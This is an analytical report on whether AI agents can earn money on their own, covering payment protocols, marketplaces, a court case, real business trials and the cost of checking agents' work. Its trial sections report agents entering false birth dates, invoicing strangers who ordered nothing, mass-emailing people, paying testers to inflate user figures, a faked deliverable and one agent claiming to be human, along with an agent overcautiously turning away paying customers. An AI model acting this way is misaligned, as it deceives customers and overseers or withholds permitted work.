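An agent can receive and spend cryptocurrency without a bank knowing who it is, because whoever has the secret key to a wallet controls the money in it. Qu and colleagues consider such wallets necessary for an agent to run without a sponsor. They point out that some services already accept cryptocurrency for access to language models and for cloud computing, two of an agent's main expenses.

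They also cite x402, a protocol for payments between programs. It takes its name from a little-used web status code, 402, which means "Payment Required". A purchase goes like this:

1. The agent requests something from a server, such as a weather forecast.
2. The server replies with the code, the price and instructions for paying.
3. The agent's software signs a payment from its wallet and repeats the request.
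4. The server has the payment checked and sends the forecast.

The agent could also sell its charts to other programs. None of these steps requires a name. A responsible person may still be needed to convert the cryptocurrency into ordinary money, because exchanges usually want to identify their customers.

AP2, a payment protocol from Google, puts more emphasis on permission. The user signs a digital record of what the agent may buy, and the seller can check that record before accepting payment. The user doesn't have to be present for the purchase, but the protocol is designed for agents that act on a user's behalf.

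An agent that can easily receive money still needs someone willing to pay it. *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, a Manifund funding appeal, describes how an operator in Poland gave an agent a server and a wallet with 21.50 USDC, a digital currency designed to be worth one US dollar per unit. After a month the wallet held 22.61 USDC, a gain of 1.11, while the operator estimated that the server cost about $10 a day. This is one person's account of one agent, but that agent already had a way to receive payment.

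An agent that pays its own costs can still depend on someone's account. Qu and colleagues call this dependence the agent's "choke point." If its computing runs through one hosting company or an account that requires identification, closing that account can stop the agent, however much money it has.

### Identity standards and marketplaces for agents

Other developers are working on ways for an agent to identify itself to websites. Under a proposed standard, Web Bot Auth, an agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests, and the website uses a published key to check whose software sent them. The site can then admit agents it recognises and block the rest. The signature identifies whoever controls the key, which will usually be the company behind the software, but it doesn't provide the name, face and tax details that Upwork asks of a freelancer.

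Some new marketplaces do accept agents as sellers, including NEAR Agent Market and ClawGig, where sami got no work. *毒牙 Day 1.2* (398894496-arch), a blog post in the voice of another agent, Duya, reports earnings of one cent for the day. Duya registered on several sites while its operator slept. It entered a competition for a $200 reward on one of them, Superteam Earn, and was still waiting for a result at the time of the post. AgentOn, where it linked a social media account and a wallet, advertised a $100,000 reward pool but had no active jobs.

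These are anecdotes, and such sites may grow, but for now agents seem to register most easily on the sites that offer the least income. This may be partly because the checks on the big marketplaces help make clients willing to pay strangers.

Agents can also hire people. Gigclaw, a small service, lets AI agents post tasks for people to do without revealing the workers' identities to the agents. But its privacy policy provides for identity verification, anti-money-laundering checks and US tax forms where the law requires them. On Upwork, a client's agent can find a freelancer and draft an offer, but the trial rules required a person to authenticate before the offer became a contract. Hiring people could help an agent finish jobs it can't do alone, though this would no longer strictly count as autonomous earning.

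### Amazon v. Perplexity

A website can write rules against agents, but US courts have so far given it limited help in enforcing them. The leading case concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. The browser's optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon for the user. *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026) dates the public dispute to November 2025. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that kept the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued.

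On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, threw out the order. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, so it had to show that Perplexity itself had intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

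The decision depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the shopper's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges held that the law applies to persons and that the Assistant is a tool, so the person accessing Amazon's computers is the shopper. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

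The court also said that the injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The appeals judges sent the case back to the lower court, where it continues.

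The ruling is of limited help to an agent looking for work. Amazon, Upwork and Fiverr can still set conditions through their terms of service, and a marketplace can suspend an account without relying on a hacking law.

The ruling also may not apply to more independent agents. The judges found that the Assistant couldn't operate wholly independently because it needed both the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity. Another court might rule differently on an agent that runs for weeks on a rented server and chooses its own jobs. If the judges' reasoning does apply to such an agent, the operator is the one accessing the site. That could protect the company that made the agent while leaving the operator responsible for anything the agent does there without permission.

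### How much access limits income

Some people who have tried to make agents earn money think access is the main obstacle. EmaadS's *An AI agent tried to make money online for a day*, a post written in the voice of a Claude agent, concludes that "the gate is never the work, it's the trust". The gates it lists include identity checks, a login tied to a real person, a payout account and an audience. WP Multitool's *My AI agent has been trying to make money for 15 days* describes an agent that was not allowed to use its operator's accounts or money and had earned nothing.

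An operator can remove many of these obstacles in an afternoon. In *I Let an AI Agent Try to Make Money Autonomously*, vesper_finch gives the agent $70 and lets it make every business decision, while the human opens the bank and platform accounts. On this view, getting access takes only a little paperwork. Small businesses already share accounts with staff and software, and an operator who expects a profit has good reason to do the same with an agent.

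These posts are anecdotes, and none compares the same agent with and without accounts. The better evidence comes from the trials by Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs, in which people supplied the accounts and the agents running the businesses still lost money or sold nothing. If access had been the main obstacle, supplying the accounts should have made more difference. EmaadS's list also mixes two problems, since an operator can supply a payout account but usually can't supply an audience.

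For an agent with a willing operator, access probably isn't what keeps income near zero today. Calling access "trivial" is still too strong, because a willing operator can't make Fiverr accept work that no human contributed to or stop a platform from suspending an account, as Zenn did to sami. Access could also matter more as agents improve. A very capable agent might handle hundreds of clients at once, but Fiverr allows its operator only one account, and a person would have to sign every contract on Upwork.

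An agent with no operator cannot use the large marketplaces unless it lies about who it is. Otherwise, it could use only cryptocurrency and the sites where agents have so far earned almost nothing.

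## Finding customers: what happened when agents ran real businesses

A willing operator can supply a bank account and a website in an afternoon, but the agent still has to find customers. Three trials in 2026 tested whether agents could do this with real money. Agents started 15 businesses in one trial and seven in another, and in the third an agent took over a phone app that was already on sale. The 23 businesses made 12 sales in total.

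### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

All 12 sales came from Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench), which Andon Labs published in December. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, and each business started with $1,000. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every business also had a US bank account, a debit card, card payments through Stripe, web hosting, a browser and email, and that its agent could start sub-agents.

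The agents came up with their own business ideas, within four rules:

- no cold outreach, meaning no unsolicited messages to strangers;
- easy refunds;
- delivery within 24 hours;
- a product that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours. Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, which was negative for all of them.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Advertising per business | Average loss per business |
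|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $65 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | At most $342 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | At most $282 | $256 |

The upper limits on advertising spending for Fable and Neon are each model's revenue plus its losses, which equals everything it spent. The losses exclude the cost of running the models, so the actual losses were larger.

Astra came first without selling anything. An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three models, so the ranking is a poor guide to which one is best at business. Each model also ran only five businesses, so one bad result can decide the order. About half of Fable's losses came from a single business.

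新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) adds that Astra's conclusion rested more on pessimism than on data. The advertising figures support this. Every sale in the trial came through Google Ads, and Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases. Its eleven sales therefore took about 650 clicks, and since it spent $1,711 altogether, each click cost at most about $2.64. At that price, Astra's $65 would buy about 25 clicks. Faisal gives 4% as a typical conversion rate for businesses run by people, and even at that rate a business would have about a one-in-three chance of making no sales from 25 clicks. Astra could hardly tell from so few visitors whether any one of its ideas was bad.

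But Astra's five businesses together would have had about 120 clicks, and if 4% of clicks led to sales, the chance of no sales would be under 1%, so something else was probably wrong too. Faisal reports that Astra read the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away people who wanted to pay. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business and filed 21 requests for human help.

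Neon did several tasks itself that the other models passed to a person, which suggests that the supposed ban on human help wasn't complete. Neon also twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form, and it promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity". An honest agent is at a disadvantage because the form is meant for people and the agent has no birth date to give.

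### Permit reports and funeral programmes

Fable's two best-selling ideas by revenue show how an agent can find real demand and still lose money.

Rescheck Desk sold energy reports to builders. In many places in the United States, a builder has to show that a new house meets the energy code before getting a permit. Builders usually do this with REScheck, a free program from the US Department of Energy that produces a compliance report from the project details they enter. Ringwood, New Jersey, asks for two signed copies of the report with the permit application (*REScheck Energy Code Compliance*).

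To produce the report, the program multiplies the area of each part of the building, such as a wall or the roof, by its U-factor, a measure of how easily heat passes through. It adds up the results and compares the total with the total for the same building built exactly to code. The building passes if its total is no higher. A builder can therefore make up for large windows with a better-insulated roof.

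The report is a good product for an agent to sell because the builder knows what it is called, needs it by a certain date and will probably look for it on Google. The software is free, so the customer is paying someone else to go through the plans and enter the numbers. There was already a market for this, in which Rescheck Review, an established seller, charges from $70. Rescheck Desk made four sales at $79 each, for a total of $316.

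It still lost $134, which means it spent $450, or about $112 for each report it sold. It recovered 70 cents of every dollar it spent, the best result of the 15 businesses. Two more sales at the same price, with no extra spending, would have given it a $24 profit.

Same Day Funeral Programs sold the printed sheets or booklets that mourners receive at a service. These customers also have a fixed date and little time, and they may not spend long comparing prices. The business made two sales for $338, or $169 each. But it spent $841 of its $1,000 and would have needed five sales to cover that. Its loss of $503 was the largest in the trial. Without it, Fable's average loss would have been $128.

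Fable's other sales were four by Santa Picked Up and one by Translated by Tomorrow, which together brought in about $44, or less than $9 each on average. A $9 sale pays for about three clicks at Fable's average price per click. No ordinary website turns one visitor in three into a customer, so a business with prices this low has to find buyers without paying for clicks.

Fable spent about $156 for each sale, and a sale brought in $63 on average. If its websites had converted 4% of clicks, the same advertising would have produced about 26 sales worth roughly $1,640, close to the $1,711 it spent. This estimate assumes the extra customers would have bought the same mix of cheap and expensive products, and it leaves out the cost of filling the extra orders and running the model. Still, it makes Andon Labs' conclusion that models are getting close to running a profitable business look reasonable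 for Fable, though much less so for Neon, which spent $1,410 and made one sale.

### An app with 61 users

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a smaller trial, in which an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol took charge of an existing business for 24 hours. The business was GutCheck, a simple iPhone app that was already in Apple's App Store and had 61 users. The agent had a Mac mini, an email address, $350, unlimited use of the model and instructions to grow the business as much as possible.

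The agent first reviewed the cash, users and subscriptions, and how people had been finding the app. It found several things to improve, correctly located them in the code and made some sound changes. It then sensibly decided that growth mattered more than engineering, and spent most of the day looking for somewhere to advertise.

Very little of the agent's marketing worked. It couldn't post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, and it ran into login errors when it tried to buy advertisements from Apple and Meta. Its best piece of marketing was probably a message for a support group's forum, which depended on a stranger's patience. The agent emailed Jeffrey Roberts, who founded the group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, and got permission to mention the app on the forum. When a bot check stopped it from posting, it asked Roberts to post the message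 instead, and he agreed.

As the deadline approached, the agent's methods got worse. It sent a lot of unwanted email to people who had tested the app, and in the last 12 hours it changed the price six times. It first asked for $4.99 a year and ended up giving the app away.

The agent also spent $99.50 on a campaign with TestFi, a service that supplies people to try out apps. It ordered 50 testers to raise the number of users and set up the campaign to encourage them to pay for the app. The agent was effectively paying people to become customers, so if this had worked, the figures would have shown growth and sales even though nobody had wanted the app. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, with no new revenue.

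Bottleneck Labs' headline says that the agent lost $447, but its balance fell only from $350 to $250.50. The difference of $99.50 is exactly the price of the testers. The remaining $347.50 is most likely the cost of running the model, because Bottleneck Labs counted losses that way in its next trial. If so, the agent's own thinking cost about three and a half times as much as everything it bought. (By coincidence, Astra's five losses in MMM-Bench also add up to $447, but those don't include the cost of the model.)

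### Thousands of emails and no customers

For its next trial, published in September, Bottleneck Labs gave seven models 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Unlike Andon Labs, it let them contact strangers. The agents sent 2,797 emails, and their only revenue was $5 that one of them paid itself.

Qwen 3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, started a service called CodeProbe that checked public software projects for problems. It wrote free reports on several projects, emailed them to the owners and offered a more thorough paid check. When it reached its email limit, it paid for a second email service and sent another 113 messages before that service blocked it. Then it noticed that Stripe automatically emails customers when a business invoices them. It sent 50 invoices to people who had ordered nothing. The invoices ranged from $49 to $599 and totaled $12,350. The agent considered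 whether sending them was too aggressive and decided that it was a legitimate way to sell.

Grok 4.5 chose to run a CV-rewriting service. It collected hundreds of email addresses from Hacker News, a discussion site where programmers had posted that they were looking for work. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three messages a day. Grok also discovered the invoice trick and billed strangers $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled all the invoices.

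A developer who accepted a free CodeProbe report in exchange for a public mention wrote that it was useful. But across all seven businesses, paid advertisements appeared on people's screens only 76 times, and the websites had only 11 genuine visitors. Even if 4% of visitors normally bought something, 11 visitors would probably have led to no sales. The trial is therefore strong evidence that these agents couldn't attract attention, but hardly any evidence about whether people would have wanted their products.

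Most of the agents also spent more than half of their time paused. One, Meta's Muse, stayed paused for over 40 hours straight. Pausing can save money when an agent has run out of ideas, but it doesn't help a new business with no visitors.

### Shops with customers nearby

Agents have done better in some shops that already had customers. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs set up one such shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office, as an experiment called Project Vend. A version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. Anthropic reports that Claudius lost money over time and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes, which became a popular novelty in the office, at a substantial loss.

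For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs made several changes, including using a newer model. In June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that after six months the machine was doing so well that it became a bit boring, and that people probably couldn't do much better. Petersson sells this kind of technology and gave no financial accounts to support this, but his claim is the best evidence that an agent can run a simple business well for a long time.

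The office machine had customers close by, an advantage that none of the online businesses had. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025*, the company had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms by that month. A few hundred people walked past the agent's products every day, and customers messaged it on Slack, a workplace chat service, to ask for particular items. For a fee, people from Andon Labs could also help with ordering and fill the machines.

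Two high-street businesses had to attract the public, and neither has clearly succeeded. In Stockholm, Andon Labs signed the lease for a café and gave an agent called Mona a budget and control of the operation. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described the café very positively two weeks after it opened. Over two months, however, the café paid its suppliers about $15,000 and had about $9,000 in sales. Some of the supplier payments may have bought stock that it could still sell, but the café also had to pay wages and rent.

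Andon Labs' store in San Francisco fared worse when a reporter from the news site SFGATE visited in September. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says that the reporter found no customers and nothing useful to buy, and that the store was losing money fast. One visit is limited evidence, since any shop has quiet hours, but an agent that chooses its own stock can fill a well-located shop with things customers don't need.

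Some of the shops' problems involved deliveries and shelves, which an online business can avoid. Two others would affect almost any agent that deals with customers.

One problem is that people can talk an agent into bad deals. Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded another Andon Labs vending machine to give away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt. A freelance agent faces the same risk whenever a client asks for a discount or another free revision. An operator can limit the damage by having ordinary software refuse any price below a fixed minimum, whatever the agent has agreed to. A minimum would also have stopped GutCheck's agent from giving the app away, which it did without anyone asking. But it wouldn't stop an agent from agreeing to extra free work.

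Agents can also lose track of past orders, as Mona did at the café. An agent that forgets what it has bought may buy it again. Online, it might pay twice for the same advertisement or forget that it promised a client a second draft by Friday. Having the scaffold include a list of open orders in each prompt would help.

### Why making things was the easy part

In all three online trials, the agents quickly got something on sale. Fifteen businesses had websites within 77 hours, and GutCheck's agent was improving an unfamiliar app on its first day. But none of the agents had much success getting people to visit and pay. Models do make money in Vending-Bench 2, but there the customers are generated by a formula.

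This is partly because the products are easy to make. If Fable can set up a permit report service in a day, so can anyone else with access to it, and the builder can already choose between free software and a firm that charges $70. A new seller then has to win customers by being better known or cheaper. The agents had no reputation, previous customers or friends to tell, so they had to pay the market price for attention, which for most of what they sold was more than the profit on a sale.

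Many of the sites where a business can reach people for free are also designed to keep software out. GutCheck's agent ran into the access problem again at this later stage, when it tried to use forums and advertising accounts. A person can supply an agent's bank account in advance, but can't easily predict every site where the agent may later try to post.

Selling also gives an agent slower and more expensive feedback than programming does. To test whether a new version of its website converted 4% of visitors instead of 1.7%, Fable would need about 800 clicks on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At $2.64 a click, that would cost about $2,100 per version, and each business had $1,000. An experienced marketer would face the same costs but would already know from years of work what tends to succeed.

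Agents can help find customers when a person handles the rest of the sale. ClawBeat's *An OpenClaw Agent ‘Made $8K/mo.’ A Human Closed All 17 Clients* (2026) describes an agent that found prospects by sending postcards.

### Whether the trials were fair to the agents

An agent with only three days to make a profit could not rely on search rankings, reviews or recommendations, which can take months to bring in customers. Sami, the agent that sold a $5 book, did so on its 85th day. The Anthropic vending machine also improved over months, although people changed its model and set-up during that time.

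More time wouldn't have helped with advertising, though, unless Fable used it to improve its websites or drop its weaker ideas. It was spending $156 to make a $63 sale, and doing that for longer would only have increased the loss. Even Rescheck Desk, its best business, was spending $112 to sell a $79 report. A few weeks of adjustment could close a gap that small, but nobody has shown that an agent would close it. The trial also ran in the weeks before Christmas, which presumably helped a business called Santa Picked Up and may have raised the price of advertising for everyone else.

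The ban on cold outreach removed one of the main ways small firms and freelancers find their first clients. Bottleneck Labs allowed cold outreach, and nearly 2,800 emails produced no sales, but most were crude bulk mail and the models were older than those in MMM-Bench. In a more restrained attempt in the same trial, GPT-5.6 Sol sent 20 messages offering to repair companies' landing pages, the first page a visitor sees. It got no replies, but 20 messages are too few to prove much. A careful agent that wrote to 200 well-chosen companies might do better, but neither trial tested this.

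New businesses run by people often lose money at first too. A founder who had spent $203 after three days and made two sales might feel encouraged, and can usually wait for profits because a job, savings or an investor pays the bills. An agent that has to support itself has only its starting money. If it lost money as fast as Fable's average business did, $1,000 would last about 16 days, not counting the cost of the model.

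None of these trials had a human control group, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Faisal's only comparison with people is the 4% conversion rate, which presumably comes mostly from established businesses that have had time to test their advertisements and collect reviews. A person who had to invent a business, build it and find customers in 77 hours under the same rules might well lose $200 too. If Andon Labs gave a few dozen people the same $1,000 and accounts, the results would show whether the agents were bad at finding customers or the task was nearly impossible for anyone.

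## Verification: how buyers tell good work from bad

A buyer has to decide whether an agent's work is good enough to pay for. This is easy for a jingle, because the buyer can listen to it. It is much harder for a 3D model of a bathroom if the buyer has no program that opens the file, or for code if the buyer can't read code. Someone has to spend time checking the work, and that time can cost more than the agent's work did.

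### What an inspection costs

Suppose a share p of an agent's deliverables is acceptable and inspecting each one costs the buyer k. The buyer then has to inspect 1/p deliverables on average to find an acceptable one, at a cost of k/p. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the RLI, which implies about 2.4 inspections per acceptable deliverable. The best agent of October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, which implies 40 inspections.

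Estimates of k vary a lot. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators in the RLI's launch tests took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a deliverable, although the median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. But these evaluators were trained, used software that could display dozens of file formats, and had the professional's version to compare with. An ordinary client has none of this. Most of the work the evaluators saw was also bad, and bad work is often quick to reject. A client can reject an empty file immediately but has to watch all of a video before accepting it. As agents improve, p rises, but k probably rises too.

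*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives a much higher figure. Experts in the relevant occupation took an average of 109 minutes to assess a deliverable, which costs $86 at typical wages. Doing the task from scratch took 404 minutes and cost $361. If the buyer keeps trying the agent until a deliverable passes, the expected cost is (m + k)/p, where m is the cost of running the model once, k is the cost of assessing the result, and p is the chance that it passes. Since m was tiny, the agent saved money only if p was above 86/361, or about 24%. GPT-4o's deliverables beat the professional's 12.5% of the time, so using it this way would have nearly doubled the cost of the work. GPT-5's won 39% of the time, which would have cut the cost by almost 40%.

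These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. In practice an agent may fail at a particular job every time, and a buyer who keeps asking for new versions will keep paying to inspect them. The formula works better as an average over many jobs. It is also a little unfair to agents, because clients have to check people's work too.

Cheaper models don't reduce the client's cost of checking the work (k). An agent can make a small software repair for about a dollar, but if the client's engineer earns $60 an hour and takes ten minutes to check it, the check costs $10.

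The formula also omits the cost of faults that the buyer misses. When other experts reviewed the deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost to a professional, they most often rated them acceptable but weaker. They rated about 3% catastrophic, a category that includes errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. One such failure could cost a buyer far more than the job was worth.

### Code that passes its tests

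Software is the easiest work to check, because a computer can run the tests. METR has compared test results with the judgement of people who would have to maintain the code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a test in which an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and found that all of them needed more work before a project could add them to its main code.

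That result is less bad than it sounds, because only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the whole task had originally taken. So the agent had saved some work, but a client who paid because the tests passed would have had to spend about half an hour on unexpected repairs.

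METR (2026) ran a larger and better study. Four maintainers from three well-known projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models, without knowing who or what had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and this time they accepted only 68% of them.

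METR divided each model's merge rate by that 68%, the rate for proven human work, so a model scores 50% if maintainers would merge 34% of its changes. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge. Without it, the figures imply that maintainers accepted about 37% of them.

Some of the rejected code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the problem. The newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025 and improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, so today's models may well do better. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do, but a buyer would have to inspect the work again after each revision.

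The maintainers rejected a third of the human-written changes, even though their projects had previously accepted that code. Standards may have risen since then, but METR thinks personal judgement also played a part. A freelance seller whose work is as good as a professional's should still expect some clients to refuse it.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that tests written for one code change may fail a different solution that works equally well. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed AI changes that had failed the tests on 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one of those issues.

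### Replacing the inspector with an AI

Most freelance work has no equivalent of a software test, so the obvious way to make inspection cheaper is to have another AI do it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to judge work for the RLI. The agent opened the AI's deliverable and the professional's in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether the client would accept the AI's work. The Center adjusted the judge's strictness on four older models until it passed about 3% of their work, close to the 3.3% that people had passed, and then tried it on two newer models.

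| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

If the judge assessed all 240 projects, it passed 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people passed 15. Even if the 43 included all 15 that people passed, at least 28 of them, or about two-thirds, were work a client would have refused.

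Yet the judge may have correctly rejected as much as 88% of GPT-5.5's bad work. It still passed more bad deliverables than good ones because GPT-5.5 produced much more bad work than good. If the judge had the same error rate on Fable 5.2, which completed 99 projects and failed 141, only about 15% of the work it passed would be bad. But the error rate may not stay the same, because the judge wrongly passed at most about 3% of the older models' work, and its mistakes became several times more common as the work got better.

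GPT-5.5's faked bathroom picture shows why. An AI judge, like the critic that reviews work before delivery, can discover the fake only by opening the 3D file and looking around. Agents are still weak at this, so the judge tends to miss the parts of the job that the worker couldn't do. Older models' failures were easier to catch because their work looked bad at first glance.

The judge's ranking of the models did closely match the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. A buyer could reasonably use a judge like this to choose which agent to hire, but not to decide whether to accept a particular bathroom.

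OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval appeared to do better. It made the same comparisons as the human experts and agreed with them 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time (a tie against a win counts as half an agreement). Two graders picking winners at random would agree 50% of the time, so even the experts were far from unanimous.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that the grader, which was based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it assessed work by OpenAI's more capable models. They connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. They also left out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't grade them reliably, for instance when it needed the internet or had to judge sounds other than speech.

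### Why careful sellers might leave

*The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, describes what can happen to a market when buyers can't judge quality. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad used car, but the argument also applies to bathroom models.

In a hypothetical market of 100 sellers, 40 are careful, and each makes a model that costs $120 to produce and is worth $200 to a client. The other 60 are careless, and their models cost $5 to produce and are worth nothing. A client who can't tell them apart has a 40% chance of getting a model worth $200, so it makes sense to pay at most $80. The careful sellers can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave. Only worthless models remain, and once clients realise this, they leave too, so 40 sales that would have benefited both sides never happen.

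The careful sellers in this example could be agents. An operator who spent $120 on a strong AI model and a critic to check its work would have to withdraw, while one who sold a cheap AI model's first draft could stay and make the same offer to thousands of clients. But the market doesn't collapse if good work becomes cheap enough to produce. An agent that could produce a sound bathroom model for $20 would still make money selling it at $80.

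Google suspended its open-source bug bounty because it received so many invalid reports, which is probably the closest real example so far of a market for lemons. Google paid only for valid reports, but it still had to pay people to sort through the invalid ones. That checking cost is the k in k/p, and it can be enough on its own to make a buyer abandon a market.

### Ways to reassure a buyer

Akerlof also discussed remedies such as guarantees and brand names. Online markets have added others, and which ones work depends on what a buyer can see.

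| Work | What the buyer can check cheaply | What may stay hidden | Remedies that suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo or jingle | Nearly everything that matters to the buyer | Copying from someone else | Escrow, reviews |
| Small software repair | Whether it passes the tests | Code that is hard to maintain | Agreed tests, escrow |
| Cleaning up a spreadsheet | Totals and a random sample of rows | Rare errors | Agreed tests, refunds |
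| 3D model or building plan | The pictures | Wrong shapes or measurements | Reviews, refunds, a hired expert |
| Research report | Style and whether the sources exist | A flawed method | Reviews, a hired expert |
| Small safety-critical program | Whether a proof is valid | A specification that omits something | Formal proof |

In **escrow**, a third party holds the buyer's money until the buyer accepts the work. This protects each side if the other disappears. It suits jobs whose faults show up quickly, because it gives no protection against faults the buyer finds after releasing the money. It doesn't make inspection cheaper, and if the two sides disagree, the third party has to inspect the work too, which makes little sense for a $5 job.

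Reviews let a buyer use other people's inspections. Five satisfied clients in a row are strong evidence of a good seller, since one who succeeds 41.3% of the time has only about a 1% chance of five straight successes. But clients can review only what they notice, so GPT-5.5's bathroom picture might have received five stars on the first day. An operator can also switch to a cheaper model and keep the account, so the old reviews describe a different model's work.

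**Refunds** help buyers tell good sellers from bad ones, because promising them costs less for a seller who rarely has to pay. On a $79 job, a seller with a 95% success rate expects to refund about $4 per sale, and one with a 41.3% success rate about $46. Refunds work best where a fault eventually becomes obvious, as when a town refuses a builder's permit report. The builder still loses the time, and the promise is worth little if the operator has already spent the money. Some clients will also demand refunds for good work.

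**Tests agreed beforehand** suit code, data and other work with measurable requirements, such as a video's length. The buyer should keep some of the tests secret. METR did this in its 2025 study, but in several runs the agent found the human developer's solution online, so METR excluded those runs. Checklists work poorly for design. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed marking schemes for the RLI and found that a deliverable could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, so they had people judge each deliverable as a whole.

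**Formal proof** comes closest to eliminating the work of inspection. The seller supplies a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification, and a proof checker verifies every step automatically. The buyer doesn't have to trust the seller, but does have to make sure that the specification describes what they want. This is practical for mathematics, encryption and small pieces of critical software, but not for work judged by taste, such as bathroom design, because nobody can write a precise specification for it.

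### Will better AI judges solve the problem?

There are good reasons to expect AI judges to improve. Checking work is often easier than doing it, and an agent that can't animate a video can still measure its length. The judges that failed on the RLI and GDPval also used models that are now outdated. METR suggested in 2025 that if AI judges could assess the less measurable parts of software work, developers could train agents on those judgements, which might close the gap between passing tests and writing mergeable code.

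Instructions alone can improve an agent's work. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its documents into images and look for mistakes before handing them in. It did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and its win rate against professionals rose by five percentage points. The share of its PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, so most still had them.

A judge is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the worker. Suppose the worker and the judge each miss 30% of the faults in the worker's deliverables. If their misses are independent, only 9% of the faults get past both. If they miss the same faults, the judge catches nothing new and 30% get through. The RLI results suggest that workers and judges miss many of the same faults in 3D work. The overlap could be worse if the seller already uses a critic built on the same model as the buyer's judge,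 because every deliverable that reaches the buyer will already have passed a very similar check.

AI judges will probably make inspection much cheaper for code, spreadsheets and text, where a judge can run the program or recalculate the totals. They are less likely to do so soon for buildings, games and animation, because both worker and judge need to become better at using the software. Improvements in models may not be enough to make inspection cheaper, because the RLI judge became less accurate when the workers improved and it didn't.

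Someone will have to keep comparing automated judges with human reviewers, using work from the latest agents. If experts inspected 50 deliverables that a judge had approved and found nothing wrong, the true share of bad work among approved deliverables could still be as high as 6%. At GDPval's $86 per inspection, the 50 inspections would cost $4,300. A marketplace could spread that cost over thousands of sales, but a homeowner buying work for a single bathroom could not.

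## Human oversight: the people behind the agent

Oversight is the work of people on the agent's side who direct, correct or approve what it does. An operator can catch a bad deliverable before the buyer sees it. The operator also has to answer for mistakes and often has to do the selling.

Suppose an agent translates restaurant menus. The person behind it might do six jobs.

| Job | What the person does |
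|---|---|
| Choosing the work | Decides that the agent will translate menus but turn down legal contracts |
| Supplying context | Tells it that one restaurant's regulars know a dish by its dialect name |
| Correcting drafts | Notices that the pine nuts have become pineapple |
| Approving risky steps | Reads the allergen list before the agent sends the file to the printer |
| Selling | Visits restaurants and agrees a price |
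| Answering for mistakes | Pays for a reprint, or deals with a diner who fell ill |

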